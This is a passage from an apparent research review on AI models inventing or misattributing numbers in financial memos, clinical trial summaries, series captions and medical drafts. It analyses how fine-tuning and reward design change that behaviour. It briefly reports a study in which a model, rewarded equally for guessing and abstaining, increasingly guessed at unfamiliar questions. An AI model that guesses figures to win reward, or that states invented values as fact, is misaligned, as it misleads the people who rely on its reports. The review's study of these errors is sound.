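In Form 13F, on which large investors list their shareholdings each quarter, the meaning of a number depends on rules outside the table. Values are in thousands of dollars in filings before 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that. A group's total also depends on which affiliated firms count as members. GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group held 256 shares in the games company Take-Two, but that was one member's holding. The group held 2,854,645 shares. Some 13F errors arose because the search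 did not retrieve the right pages.

Across all filings, the three models made 350 claims that stated the direction of a change and passed the check on digits. Of these, 20 (about 6%) still gave the wrong direction.

Questions that cover several years seem to make such errors more likely. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about single filings, comparisons between companies, and one company over several years. Wrong periods and invented trends made up a larger share of errors on the multi-year questions than on the other two kinds. In one case, a share of revenue fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but a model swapped the two figures and reported a rise. GPT-5 with web search, the best model on these questions, answered 43.5% fully correctly, compared with 85.9% for human experts. Language models, including GPT-5, labelled the errors, so the exact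 error shares are uncertain.

The closest 2026 equivalent to Cao and colleagues' summaries is the set of investment memos tested in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026). Four models wrote 1,440 memos of about 1,000 words each from companies' official filings. A program then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with the same filings.

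| Model | Claims the filings contradict | Contradicted claims per memo | Memos with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 1.12 | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 0.64 | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 0.57 | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.19% | 0.63 | 41.1% |

Each memo contains around 50 claims, so even a low error rate per claim leaves many memos with errors. If DeepSeek's errors were spread at random, a memo with 48 claims would have a 43% chance of containing at least one, close to the actual 40%. GPT-5.5 made more errors, but in fewer memos. The rates per claim are lower than those of the 2023 models, although the two studies define errors differently and not every claim in the memos is a number. The number of errors per document is no lower than the 0.35 to 0.8 in the older, much shorter summaries.

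Of the 1,063 contradicted claims, 774 had a wrong value and 155 a wrong growth calculation. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of a sample of 200. The true number of unsupported figures is probably higher, because Luo and colleagues counted a claim as an error only if the filings contradicted it. If a model invented a figure that the filings neither supported nor contradicted, the program would mark it "unverified", a label that covered 5% to 11% of claims.

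The remaining 134 contradicted claims were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. GPT-5.5 made 132 of them. For example, its memo on Home Depot states in three places that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release reports a 0.8% increase. The prompt forbade unsupported figures, which may have made GPT-5.5 too cautious, but the other models had the same instruction and made this mistake only twice in total.

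## Financial fine-tuning: figures remembered from training

The general models in the tests on annual reports seldom invented figures, but a small model can start doing so after brief training on financial writing. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) asked such a model to summarize short financial texts that contained no amounts of money. The share of summaries containing an invented sum rose from 0.8% before the training to 96.7% afterwards. Li and Liu used only supervised fine-tuning, so their results show how a model may behave when preference training begins.

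They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a slightly later version of the model in the ventilator study, and compared three versions of it:

- The base model had no further training.
- The finance model trained on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and lists of risks, written in the style of company reports.
- The mixed model also trained on about 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

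Each version summarized the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real 10-K reports. Half of the texts contained amounts, and some of the others gave only percentages.

Li and Liu sort invented figures into three levels, according to how hard they are to detect.

| Level | What counts | Example | How the program looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | An invented sum with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Currency marker next to a number |
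| Covert-explicit | An invented amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | Number missing from the source |
| Covert-implicit | An unsupported claim about a change or state | "revenue increased" | Listed phrase whose key word is missing from the source |

They also distinguish numerical competence, the ability to calculate correctly when asked, from "numerical discipline", their name for numerical restraint with absolute amounts. They measure numerical discipline as the share of summaries without an overt invented sum when the source has no amounts.

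### Sums where the source has none

The base model wrote an overt invented sum for one of the 120 texts without amounts (0.8%), the finance model for 116 (96.7%) and the mixed model for 108 (90.0%). These are the most reliable figures in the experiment, because any sum of money in a summary of such a text must be unsupported. Two people checked a sample of the outputs and agreed on every overt case from these texts.

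On a scale from 1 to 5, the finance model's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Although each score is based on only ten samples, the contrast is large. The automatic scoring penalized unsupported numbers heavily. A developer who scored only layout and terminology could have concluded that training had improved the model.

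### The same figures in unrelated summaries

The invented sums were often identical from one summary to the next. Li and Liu call this template injection, meaning that the model inserts a stock phrase or figure regardless of what the source contains. They counted how many of each model's 240 summaries contained certain phrases, and found none of these phrases in the base model's summaries.

| Phrase | Finance model | Mixed model |
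|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
| "growth of 11%" | 9% | 20% |

A correct figure can follow the wording in the first row, so the wording alone is not an error. On the synthetic texts with amounts, every summary by the finance model contained at least one listed phrase, but the program found an overt invented sum in only 47 of 80. The repeated amounts are stronger evidence, because it is unlikely that half of 240 different texts all support the figure of USD 1,011 million, especially when the base model never wrote it.

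In the printed example, the source text gives a 142% rise in a company's data center revenue in fiscal 2025, but not the amount. The base model kept the 142%. The finance model gave company revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million and a decline in operating income. The mixed model also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but with growth of 11% and operating cash flow of USD 1,011 million. Its output also included a 14% rise in data center revenue to USD 1.1 billion.

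That last claim is a complete invented trajectory. The source contains neither the 14% rise nor the USD 1.1 billion figure, yet a reader could use them to calculate a value of about USD 965 million for the year before. The 14% may be a truncated 142%, but the USD 1.1 billion has no similar explanation.

The program detects this summary because of the sums. It would probably miss a summary that changed only the growth rate, from 142% to 14%, although that is the most misleading change in the example. Percentages belong to the third level, where the program accepts a claim if its key word appears anywhere in the source, and this source contains the word "growth".

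Other research on fine-tuning describes similar behaviour. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that a fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a related effect, "priming", in which a model may apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts.

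As with the chest X-ray reports, the training summaries could have contained figures missing from their inputs. Li and Liu don't report whether they did, and they describe their account of template injection as "descriptive rather than explanatory". They have published the scripts that generate the training data, so someone could check the pairs of inputs and summaries for this mismatch and for figures such as 1,011.

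### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that arithmetic training increases invention. Across all 240 texts, the share of summaries with an overt invented sum rose from 82.5% for the finance model to 90.8% for the mixed model. The separate counts for each kind of text show a different pattern.

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Base | Finance | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
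| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 10-K excerpts, no amounts | 40 | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| 10-K excerpts, with amounts | 40 | 14 | 36 | 34 |

The count rose only for the synthetic texts with amounts and stayed the same or fell in the other groups. By Li and Liu's measure of restraint, the mixed model did slightly better than the finance model, although the difference may be due to chance. A gap of eight outputs would occur by chance between 1% and 8% of the time, depending on which texts each model got right.

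The synthetic texts with amounts are short, structured tables, and the calculation exercises also used tables built from templates. The mixed model may have treated these texts as exercises and calculated new figures from them. Li and Liu do not say whether their program allowed for correct arithmetic, so it may have counted some correctly calculated figures as inventions.

The program also makes mistakes when a text contains amounts. It flagged 14 of the base model's 40 summaries of such 10-K excerpts. A currency format such as "$X million" was enough to trigger the rule. Li and Liu concede that the model had copied those figures correctly, but they don't discuss whether the same problem inflates the counts for the other two models.

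Their human check suggests that it does so only slightly. Two annotators read outputs for 50 of the texts. Where the two agreed, the program had raised seven false alarms about overt sums, six of them on the base model, and had missed one real case out of 88. However, only 28 of those texts contained amounts. The reported numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the agreement figures cover 200 judgements but the error figures cover only 150.

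The program is much less reliable at the other two levels. It missed 34 of 73 covert-explicit cases, nearly all in summaries of texts without amounts. Li and Liu report a rate of zero for all three models on those texts, but that must be wrong for the fine-tuned models. For covert-implicit claims, the program missed 16 of 35 and often flagged the base model for repeating statements from the source. The reported increases at these levels therefore add little evidence against arithmetic training.

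#### The control with more financial text

The mixed model had 3,500 training examples and the finance model only 1,000, so the amount of training might explain a difference between them. Li and Liu therefore trained a control model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It wrote overt invented sums in 64.6% of its summaries, 26.2 percentage points below the mixed model. They take this to confirm that the kind of training matters more than the amount.

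But on all 27 synthetic texts for which Li and Liu inspected the control's output, the control repeated one sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. The repeated sentences mostly contained correct figures from the source. This repetition left fewer chances to include an invented sum, so the 64.6% is artificially low. Li and Liu acknowledge this when they compare the control with the finance model, yet they write that the gap of 26.2 points "remains unaffected". The gap is affected, because they calculated it from the same 64.6%. If the control had written complete summaries and invented sums as often as the finance model, the gap would have been 8.3 points.

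Even a clean control wouldn't isolate the effect of arithmetic, because the mixed model also trained on questions and answers. Isolating it would take a model trained only on financial writing and calculations, with results reported separately for texts with and without amounts.

#### How competent were the models?

The evidence on competence comes from a different model, trained only on calculations. On 50 financial problems, training raised its share of answers within 1% of the correct value from zero to only 32%, and 6% were exactly right. Li and Liu rate the mixed model's competence as "high" but give no score for it on these problems. The claim that a single model became better at arithmetic while losing restraint is therefore plausible but not directly measured.

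The paper's abstract gives the mixed model's rate as 98%, but its tables consistently give 90.8%. The appendix refers to "original findings" from a smaller set of synthetic texts, so the 98% is probably left over from an earlier version. The base model's overall rate also varies, appearing as 5.4%, 5.8% and 6.3% (15 of 240). None of these discrepancies affects the main result on texts without amounts.

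### Remembered figures or favourite digits?

A figure can recur in a model's output without coming from a particular training example. All eight amounts in Li and Liu's full list of stock phrases use only the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8, and seven of them begin with 1. Eight figures remembered from varied financial texts would probably contain a wider range of digits. The amounts may instead be what the model produces when it has to write a number with nothing to base it on.

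In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) investigated such preferences. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of real-world numbers:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Here $d$ is a digit from 1 to 9, and $P(d)$ is the share of numbers that begin with it. The formula gives about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. By this rule, two or three of Li and Liu's eight amounts should begin with 1.

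Shao and colleagues confirmed that digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text follow a similar pattern. They then built seven sets of arithmetic questions, each with more than 1,000 examples, whose correct answers used every digit from 0 to 9 equally often. An unbiased model would therefore use each digit about 10% of the time. Six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and other families all wrote too many small digits. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of Mistral-7B's output.

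Shao and colleagues found that small digits were even more common among the first wrong digits in the models' incorrect answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to identify the last number in a list that ended with 1.81 and 8.26, and chose 1.81. In another, a model restating an equation wrote 14110 instead of 14100. Errors like these could happen in any restatement, since they don't depend on difficult calculation.

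To find the source of the preference for 1, the researchers examined the models' internal activity as each digit was generated. The preference appeared mainly in the last layers and came mostly from the feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately. Some neurons there strongly favour particular digits. Across the model, the strength of these preferences had a correlation of 0.949 with how common each digit was in the training text.

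They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On one set of questions, the share of 1s in Mistral's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy changed only slightly and inconsistently, from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3 across four models and four kinds of question. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 5.05% of the answers to linear equations changed from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% must have changed from right to wrong.

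Shao and colleagues treat the corrected answers as evidence that digit preference causes some errors. That may be true, but almost any disturbance to a model would fix some answers and spoil others. Their case would be stronger if switching off random neurons corrected fewer answers. Shao and colleagues make no causal claim about the training text, and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

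Later training can also create favourite numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that open models give to each possible answer when asked for a random whole number. In all 15 pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions spread its choices less evenly than the version before that training. With a prompt that made it answer immediately, the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B gave practically all the probability to 17 when choosing from 1 to 30. The trained models also avoided multiples of ten, but they did not share a favourite. Nobody fully knows how such habits arise. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, changed one model's choice from 17 to 15 by altering a single neuron, but they leave open how training produced the preference.

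Summarizing a report is a different task from choosing a random number, but the two are similar when the report has no figure to copy. Li and Liu's software always picked the most probable next token, which would make even a weak preference look absolute. If a model gave 1 a 30% chance of being the next digit and every other digit a lower chance, the software would write 1 every time. Repeating "USD 1011 million" in 120 summaries therefore doesn't require a strong memory of that figure.

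But digit bias can't be the whole explanation. The base model presumably had similar preferences, and it left the sums out. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to include a sum in the summary, and the value could then come from either memory or a preference for certain digits. A simple preference for small digits also doesn't explain why 3 and 8 appear in the eight amounts while 2 never does. Sampling many summaries of the same text would help separate the explanations. If the model remembers 1,011, that amount should remain far more common than neighbours such as 1,012 or 1,021, while a loose digit preference should produce a wider range of amounts.

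### What preference training would start from

Developers often build preference pairs from the supervised model's own outputs, which is a problem if that model invents sums in most of its summaries. If 96.7% of summaries contain an invented sum and two summaries of the same text are independent, both will contain one in 93.5% of pairs. Only about 6% of pairs will contrast a summary that has an invented sum with one that doesn't. When both contain one, reviewers can choose the better layout or the more plausible figure, but they can't choose a summary without an invented sum. Two summaries of the same text also tend to resemble each other, so the real share of useful pairs may be lower.

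The base model could supply better texts for the preferred side, since 119 of its 120 summaries of texts without amounts contained no overt invented sum. Pairing them with the finance model's summaries would put the unsupported sums on the rejected side almost every time. But the two models' summaries would also differ in style, whereas deleting the sums from the finance model's own summaries would make pairs that differ only in those sums. Li and Liu propose training on contrasting examples and rewarding restraint, but tested neither.

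Whether such rewards work depends on how they treat a missing answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained Llama-2-7B by reinforcement learning to answer questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If $p$ is the chance that a guess is right, its average reward is

$$2p-3(1-p)=5p-3.$$

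When abstaining also lost 3 points, any guess with some chance of being right scored higher on average, and the model increasingly guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining lost nothing, guessing scored higher on average only if $p$ was above 60%, and the model increasingly abstained. Suppose an invented earlier oxygen setting has a 20% chance of being right. Writing it earns an average of −2 points, so a model should write it under the first rule and leave it out under the second. A reviewer who marks a note down as heavily for a missing value as for a wrong one is applying the first rule.

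The same researchers found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning. On unfamiliar questions, models gave the kind of answer they had seen in unfamiliar training examples, whether a guess or "I don't know". Supervised training can therefore make a model more or less likely to withhold an answer it doesn't know. Li and Liu's training data included no explicit signals about when to avoid giving a number.

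Rewards for abstaining have produced mixed results on questions about time. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used questions whose right response was sometimes "No Answer", such as who an actress was married to in a year after her divorce. Supervised fine-tuning made models overconfident. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct abstentions raised their rate by 20% over supervised training alone. Zhou and colleagues warn, however, that reinforcement learning carried similar risks of overconfidence.

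Results from supervised fine-tuning don't reliably predict the effects of later preference training. In the hospital summaries, supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the number of errors, while DPO roughly halved it. Zahraei and colleagues found instead that DPO did more harm when models summarized documents containing claims they had learned to reject. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reported such claims faithfully 4.2 percentage points less often than claims it accepted. After DPO, the gap was 31.2 points. Most of those claims were not about numbers, and nobody seems to have added preference training to Li and Liu's experiment or repeated it on the strongest models of 2026.

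## Trial results and measurement series: wrong effect sizes and directions

A summary of a clinical trial must give the size and direction of the treatment's effect, and a description of a series of measurements must give the direction of change. Few published tests count errors in either. The best evidence from 2026 suggests that strong models calculate most scientific results correctly, and that many of the remaining errors are real numbers taken from the wrong outcome, experiment or time. Words such as "rising" are harder to judge, because researchers seldom state how large or steady a change must be to count as "rising".

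### Eighteen hundred trial summaries

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, built a benchmark from 200 completed trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical studies. The trials covered cancer (146), mental health (34) and type 2 diabetes (20). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial three times, once each for healthcare providers, patients and insurers, for a total of 1,800 summaries. The prompt contained the trial's posted results, with instructions to write 150 to 200 words, use no outside information, and acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in.

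One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six criteria, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The table gives four of these, omitting coverage of the main outcomes and reporting of harms. A summary that is faulty on a criterion loses one or two points, so the average score limits how many summaries can be faulty.

| What the annotator scored | Average score | Summaries with at least a minor fault |
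|---|---|---|
| Claims that go beyond the trial data | 1.55 | 37 to 51 of 51 |
| Numerical results, such as effect sizes, percentages and p-values | 2.29 | 18 to 36 of 51 |
| Balance between favourable and unfavourable findings | 2.71 | 8 to 15 of 51 |
| Statistical claims, such as significance and confidence intervals | 2.73 | 7 to 14 of 51 |

At least a third of the summaries therefore had some fault in their numbers. The score doesn't separate a wrong effect size from a misquoted percentage, and direction of effect has no score of its own. If a summary reported that a drug raised pain scores by 12% when the drug had lowered them by 12%, the annotator would presumably give a lower score for numerical results, just as for a wrong p-value.

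Unsupported claims were even more common, and at least 23 of the 51 summaries must have contained a clear violation. These claims need not involve numbers, as in Williams's example of a sentence about how a drug works that has no basis in the trial record.

The evidence about numbers comes from one annotator's reading of 51 summaries. The other summaries received only an automatic score, from a small program that estimates whether the record implies each sentence. On the 51 summaries, which received both kinds of score, the automatic score had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's score for unsupported claims. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the automatic score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this increase can't show whether they made fewer unsupported claims.

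Other evaluations of research summaries provide little evidence on effect sizes. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a panel of five models checked summaries of prostate cancer papers that models from about 2024 had generated. The panel judged 9.6% of the facts unsupported, but the researchers did not count numbers separately. *Trial Files* describes a check of 30 trial summaries from autumn 2025 that covered the sample size and the main outcome measured, but not the effect size.

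### A real result under the wrong name

*MetaRigor* (2026) describes a misattributed result from SELECT2, a trial of surgical clot removal after stroke. The trial's report gives both deaths in hospital and deaths within 90 days. An AI agent had to extract the 90-day figures for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials, but it used the hospital figures.

| Deaths | With clot removal | Without clot removal | Ratio of death rates |
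|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital (what the agent used) | 42 of 178 (24%) | 44 of 174 (25%) | 0.93 |
| Within 90 days (what it needed) | 68 of 177 (38%) | 71 of 171 (42%) | 0.93 |

The ratio is nearly the same in both rows, so the treatment effect looks right, but the risk of death is about 15 percentage points too low in each group.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. Models make the same kind of mistake with annual reports.

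The newest models seem to make few errors of either kind. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 revise research papers using the raw results of 10 projects. The models added or changed 1,192 numbers, most of them new calculations. In a random sample of 300, two separate audits by models agreed on 13 errors, or about 4%. People then recalculated 122 of the 300, including all the disputed ones, and found 16 errors.

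Some errors changed the size of an effect. One paper reported 48 percentage points where the data showed 24, because the model had treated 48 episodes out of 200 as a percentage. Another reported a reduction of 6.8, calculated from a different set of runs, instead of 5.9. None of the printed examples reverses the direction of an effect.

None of these studies compares a model before and after preference training, but Nguyen and Bagci tested the effect of selecting text by a reviewing model's score. In each of four rounds, the writing model produced three revisions and kept the one that the reviewing model scored highest. In a control condition, it revised without a review and kept one revision at random. Selection by score did not consistently raise the error rate per number, but the reviewed papers contained more numbers, and so more wrong ones in total.

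Scores of this kind would be a weak signal for training. In 60 other papers, Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers so that they contradicted the rest of the text. This lowered the reviewing models' scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100, although more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one false value. The researchers conclude that the reviewers found the errors but barely penalized them. Some reviewers may not have noticed the errors, however, because a review that merely repeated a false value in its summary of the paper would also count as quoting it.

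### Invented values and overgeneral conclusions

A summary can also mislead when every number in it is correct. Suppose a trial record reads: "After 12 weeks, average HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points lower with the drug than with placebo in 120 adults with type 2 diabetes." HbA1c is a test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

| Restatement | Error |
|---|---|
| "The drug lowered HbA1c from 8.1% to 7.5%" | Invented values |
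| "HbA1c was 0.6 points higher with the drug" | Reversed direction |
| "HbA1c was 0.6 points lower after 24 weeks" | Value attached to the wrong time |
| "The drug lowers HbA1c by 0.6 points in people with diabetes" | Overgeneral conclusion |

The last sentence extends a result from 120 adults with one type of diabetes to everyone with the disease. Removing unsupported numbers would correct the first restatement but leave the last one unchanged, because its 0.6 is in the record. A study that counts both errors together can't show whether a model invents values.

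For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers planted errors in manuscripts to test AI reviewers. They treated altered values, strengthened conclusions and reversed trends as separate types of error. For example, they altered a value by changing a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times. They strengthened a conclusion by changing a statement that a method "performs comparably" to earlier ones to say that it "consistently surpasses" them all.

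### Daily summaries of blood pressure and heart rate

Judging a description of a measured series requires a list of what the series shows. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) made this list by applying fixed limits to data from medical and movement sensors in the homes of people with dementia. For example, a systolic blood pressure above 140 mmHg counts as abnormally high, and an abnormality that lasts at least 30 minutes also counts as a sustained event. A program then checks whether the model's summary of the day names the vital sign together with a phrase such as "high blood pressure".

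This method prompts the model for trends but doesn't compute them. The list contains only abnormal values and their durations, so neither a true "rising" nor a false one would match anything on it. The program flags claims without a match as hallucinations, but Shukla and colleagues do not report how many it flagged.

They describe two errors. On one day a patient's systolic pressure was 177, but the summary stated that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". On another, the pressure peaked at 188 at 14:36 and was still 178 at 17:55, but the summary gave a peak of 150 and placed the episode between 13:00 and 13:30. Under the matching rule, the second summary would receive credit because it correctly calls the pressure abnormally high.

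Across 100 test days, four open models from the Llama and Gemma families reported at most 2.1% of the abnormal values when they received the raw readings as text. With precomputed averages and extremes, they reported 19% to 37%. Gemini 2.5 Pro received plots instead and reported 46%, along with every sustained event. The comparison isn't fair, because no other model received plots and Gemini's prompt included sentences to use, such as "Systolic BP was Abnormally High", which match what the scoring program searches for. The prompt for raw readings didn't include the limits for abnormal values. The scores for sustained events are all multiples of 20%, so there may have been as few as five such events.

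A language model that rated the summaries for clarity gave Llama-3-8B's summaries 4.0 out of 5 both when they reported none of the abnormal values and when they reported a third of them, so a developer who relied on that rating would have missed the improvement.

### When is a series "steadily rising"?

An invented earlier value is easy to define as a number the record doesn't support. An unsupported trend word, such as "rising", is harder to define because the word has to follow from the readings by some rule, and different rules can give different answers.

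In a constructed example, a nurse measures a patient's systolic pressure every hour from 08:00 to 13:00, and a model describes the pressure as "steadily rising".

| Time | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 128 | 135 | 126 | 137 | 130 | 136 |

The first-to-last change is 136 − 128 = +8 mmHg, or about 6%, but it depends heavily on where the series starts. From 09:00 onward, the change is only +1 mmHg.

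The slope of the best-fitting straight line uses all the readings:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

- $t_i$ is the time of reading $i$ in hours after 08:00, and $\bar t$ is the average time, 2.5.
- $y_i$ is the pressure at that time, and $\bar y$ is the average pressure, 132.
- $b$ is the slope in mmHg per hour.

The numerator is 18 and the denominator is 17.5, so the slope is about 1.03 mmHg per hour, and the line rises 5.1 mmHg over five hours. If the pressure were varying randomly around a constant level, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur about 41% of the time.

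The first-to-last change and the slope both support "rising", but a test that requires a trend to stand out from random variation does not. "Steadily" also implies that the changes were even, but the hourly changes were +7, −9, +11, −7 and +6.

A usable rule has to settle these questions before anyone reads the model's text. One reasonable version has four steps:

1. Take the period that the sentence describes, or the whole series if it names none.
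2. Choose the smallest change that matters for this quantity, and call it $d$.
3. Accept "rising" if the fitted line climbs by more than $d$ over the period.
4. Accept "steadily" only if, in addition, no reading is more than $d$ below the one before it.

If $d$ is 5 mmHg, "rising" is right because the line climbs 5.1, but "steadily" is wrong because the pressure twice fell by more than 5. If $d$ is 10, neither fall is large enough to matter, but the line climbs too little to count as rising. "Steadily rising" is wrong under this rule for any value of $d$, because it would need a $d$ that is both below 5.1 and at least 9, while "rising" alone is right or wrong depending on $d$.

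Someone who knows the measurement has to choose $d$. A 5 mmHg change in blood pressure may be normal variation between two cuff readings, but a 5 °C change in body temperature would be an emergency.

### Captions for charts and series

Older collections of captioned series, such as TRUCE (2021) and TADACap (2024), mostly used short captions that name a simple pattern. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) used longer descriptions. It tested models on 1,746 real series, each given as numbers and as a line chart, on topics from crime to farm output. A language model then extracted any minimum, maximum, mean or standard deviation (a measure of spread) from their captions. A value counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true one, and omissions were not penalized.

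By this measure, strong models copy values almost perfectly but are less accurate when they calculate them. GPT-5.1 gave the right maximum in 100% of the captions that stated one, the right mean in 93% and the right standard deviation in 52%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.5%, 97% and 72%.

The 5% margin is too wide for some trends. Papua New Guinea's yearly death rate between 2017 and 2021 ranged only from 6.40 to 6.68 per 1,000 people. A caption could swap the lowest and highest values, and the check would accept both. Idefics 2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote that this rate had "been increasing since 2017". The rate ended 2.6% higher than it began, but in 2020 it was below its starting value. The reference caption describes the same series as "relatively stable". Zhou and colleagues state no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

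Their own error analysis shows how easily such judgements go wrong. They criticize a caption by LLaVA 1.6, another open model, for the phrase "increased steadily", but the printed caption has only "a general upward trend". The caption's clearer errors are in its dates, since it puts the peak of El Salvador's farm input index in 2018 instead of 2017 and a dip in 2016 instead of 2014. When the researchers gave the model the chart without the numbers, it invented a trajectory, writing that the index rose "from 90.5 in 2009 to around 100 in 2010".

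Matching values to dates is also difficult for newer models. GPT-5.1 picked the right value for a given time in only 47% of multiple-choice questions about series of six numbers. The researchers had deliberately made the question set hard by removing questions that another model answered correctly.

Letting a model calculate with code seems to help. QwenVL gave the right mean in 50% of cases when it wrote captions directly and in 98.5% when it wrote Python code to generate them. However, the version that wrote code was apparently larger, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

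Zhou and colleagues also trained several open models on about 16,000 captions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave Gemini the mean and other statistics, but the models had to calculate these themselves in the tests. With training, the share of Idefics 2's captions that mentioned an average or similar value rose from 14% to 95.5%, and the share with a comparison rose from 6.5% to 95.6%. Its accuracy for the mean rose from 46% to 86%.

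The researchers present the trained model's caption for Papua New Guinea as a success because its mean of 6.49 is close to the true 6.52. But the same caption states that the global death rate fell from 7.57 to 7.16 over the period, whereas the reference caption states that it rose from 7.53 to 8.57. The untrained model's caption made no comparison with the rest of the world, so this error appeared only after training. The accuracy score counts the mean but not the global figures, because it ignores figures about anything other than the series itself.

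In a second example with the same problem, the researchers criticize a trained version of LLaVA for giving the mean of Malawi's farm productivity index as 99.88 instead of 98.93, a 1% error that would pass their own check. The caption also gives the country's historical mean as 94.84 instead of 61.88, which makes a large improvement look modest. The check doesn't cover historical figures either. Zhou and colleagues report how often the trained models added comparisons, but not how often those comparisons were wrong.

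## Human reviewers: which wrong numbers they miss and which texts they prefer

Whether preference training on human judgements discourages invented figures depends partly on how often reviewers notice them. Doctors who check AI drafts remove some kinds of error much more reliably than others, and a model's output can mislead reviewers who are short of time more easily after preference training. Careful reviewers who have the record can catch even unsupported trends, but few studies report separately how often people notice wrong numbers.

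### Doctors checking AI drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in October 2026, that measured which errors doctors corrected in AI-written discharge documents from a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing them. The researchers did not plant any errors in the drafts.

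| Error in the draft | Total | Corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

If the errors were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. They may not have been independent, since a model that misreads one abbreviation can repeat the mistake in many drafts. The researchers rated none of the errors left in the final records as having serious consequences, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well.

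The 82% measures detection imperfectly, because doctors may have deleted some additions only to shorten the text. They may also have kept an unsupported addition because they had treated the child and knew it was true.

Yesil does not report results for numbers separately. An invented earlier value is an unsupported addition by definition, but it may be as hard to notice as a wrong expansion. In "FiO2 weaned from 60% to 50%", only "from 60%" is invented, and it appears where readers expect a number. It is not known whether doctors would remove such a value as often as they removed the additions in this trial.

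In an earlier simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). Between 13 and 15 of the doctors did not fix the errors adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

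If those ranges describe the four drafts separately, seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and several others edited it without fixing the error. A hospital that counted only edits would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch. The results may overstate how often doctors miss false numbers, because an omission, unlike a false number, leaves nothing on the page to notice. Despite the errors, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

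### Assertive writing and unnoticed errors

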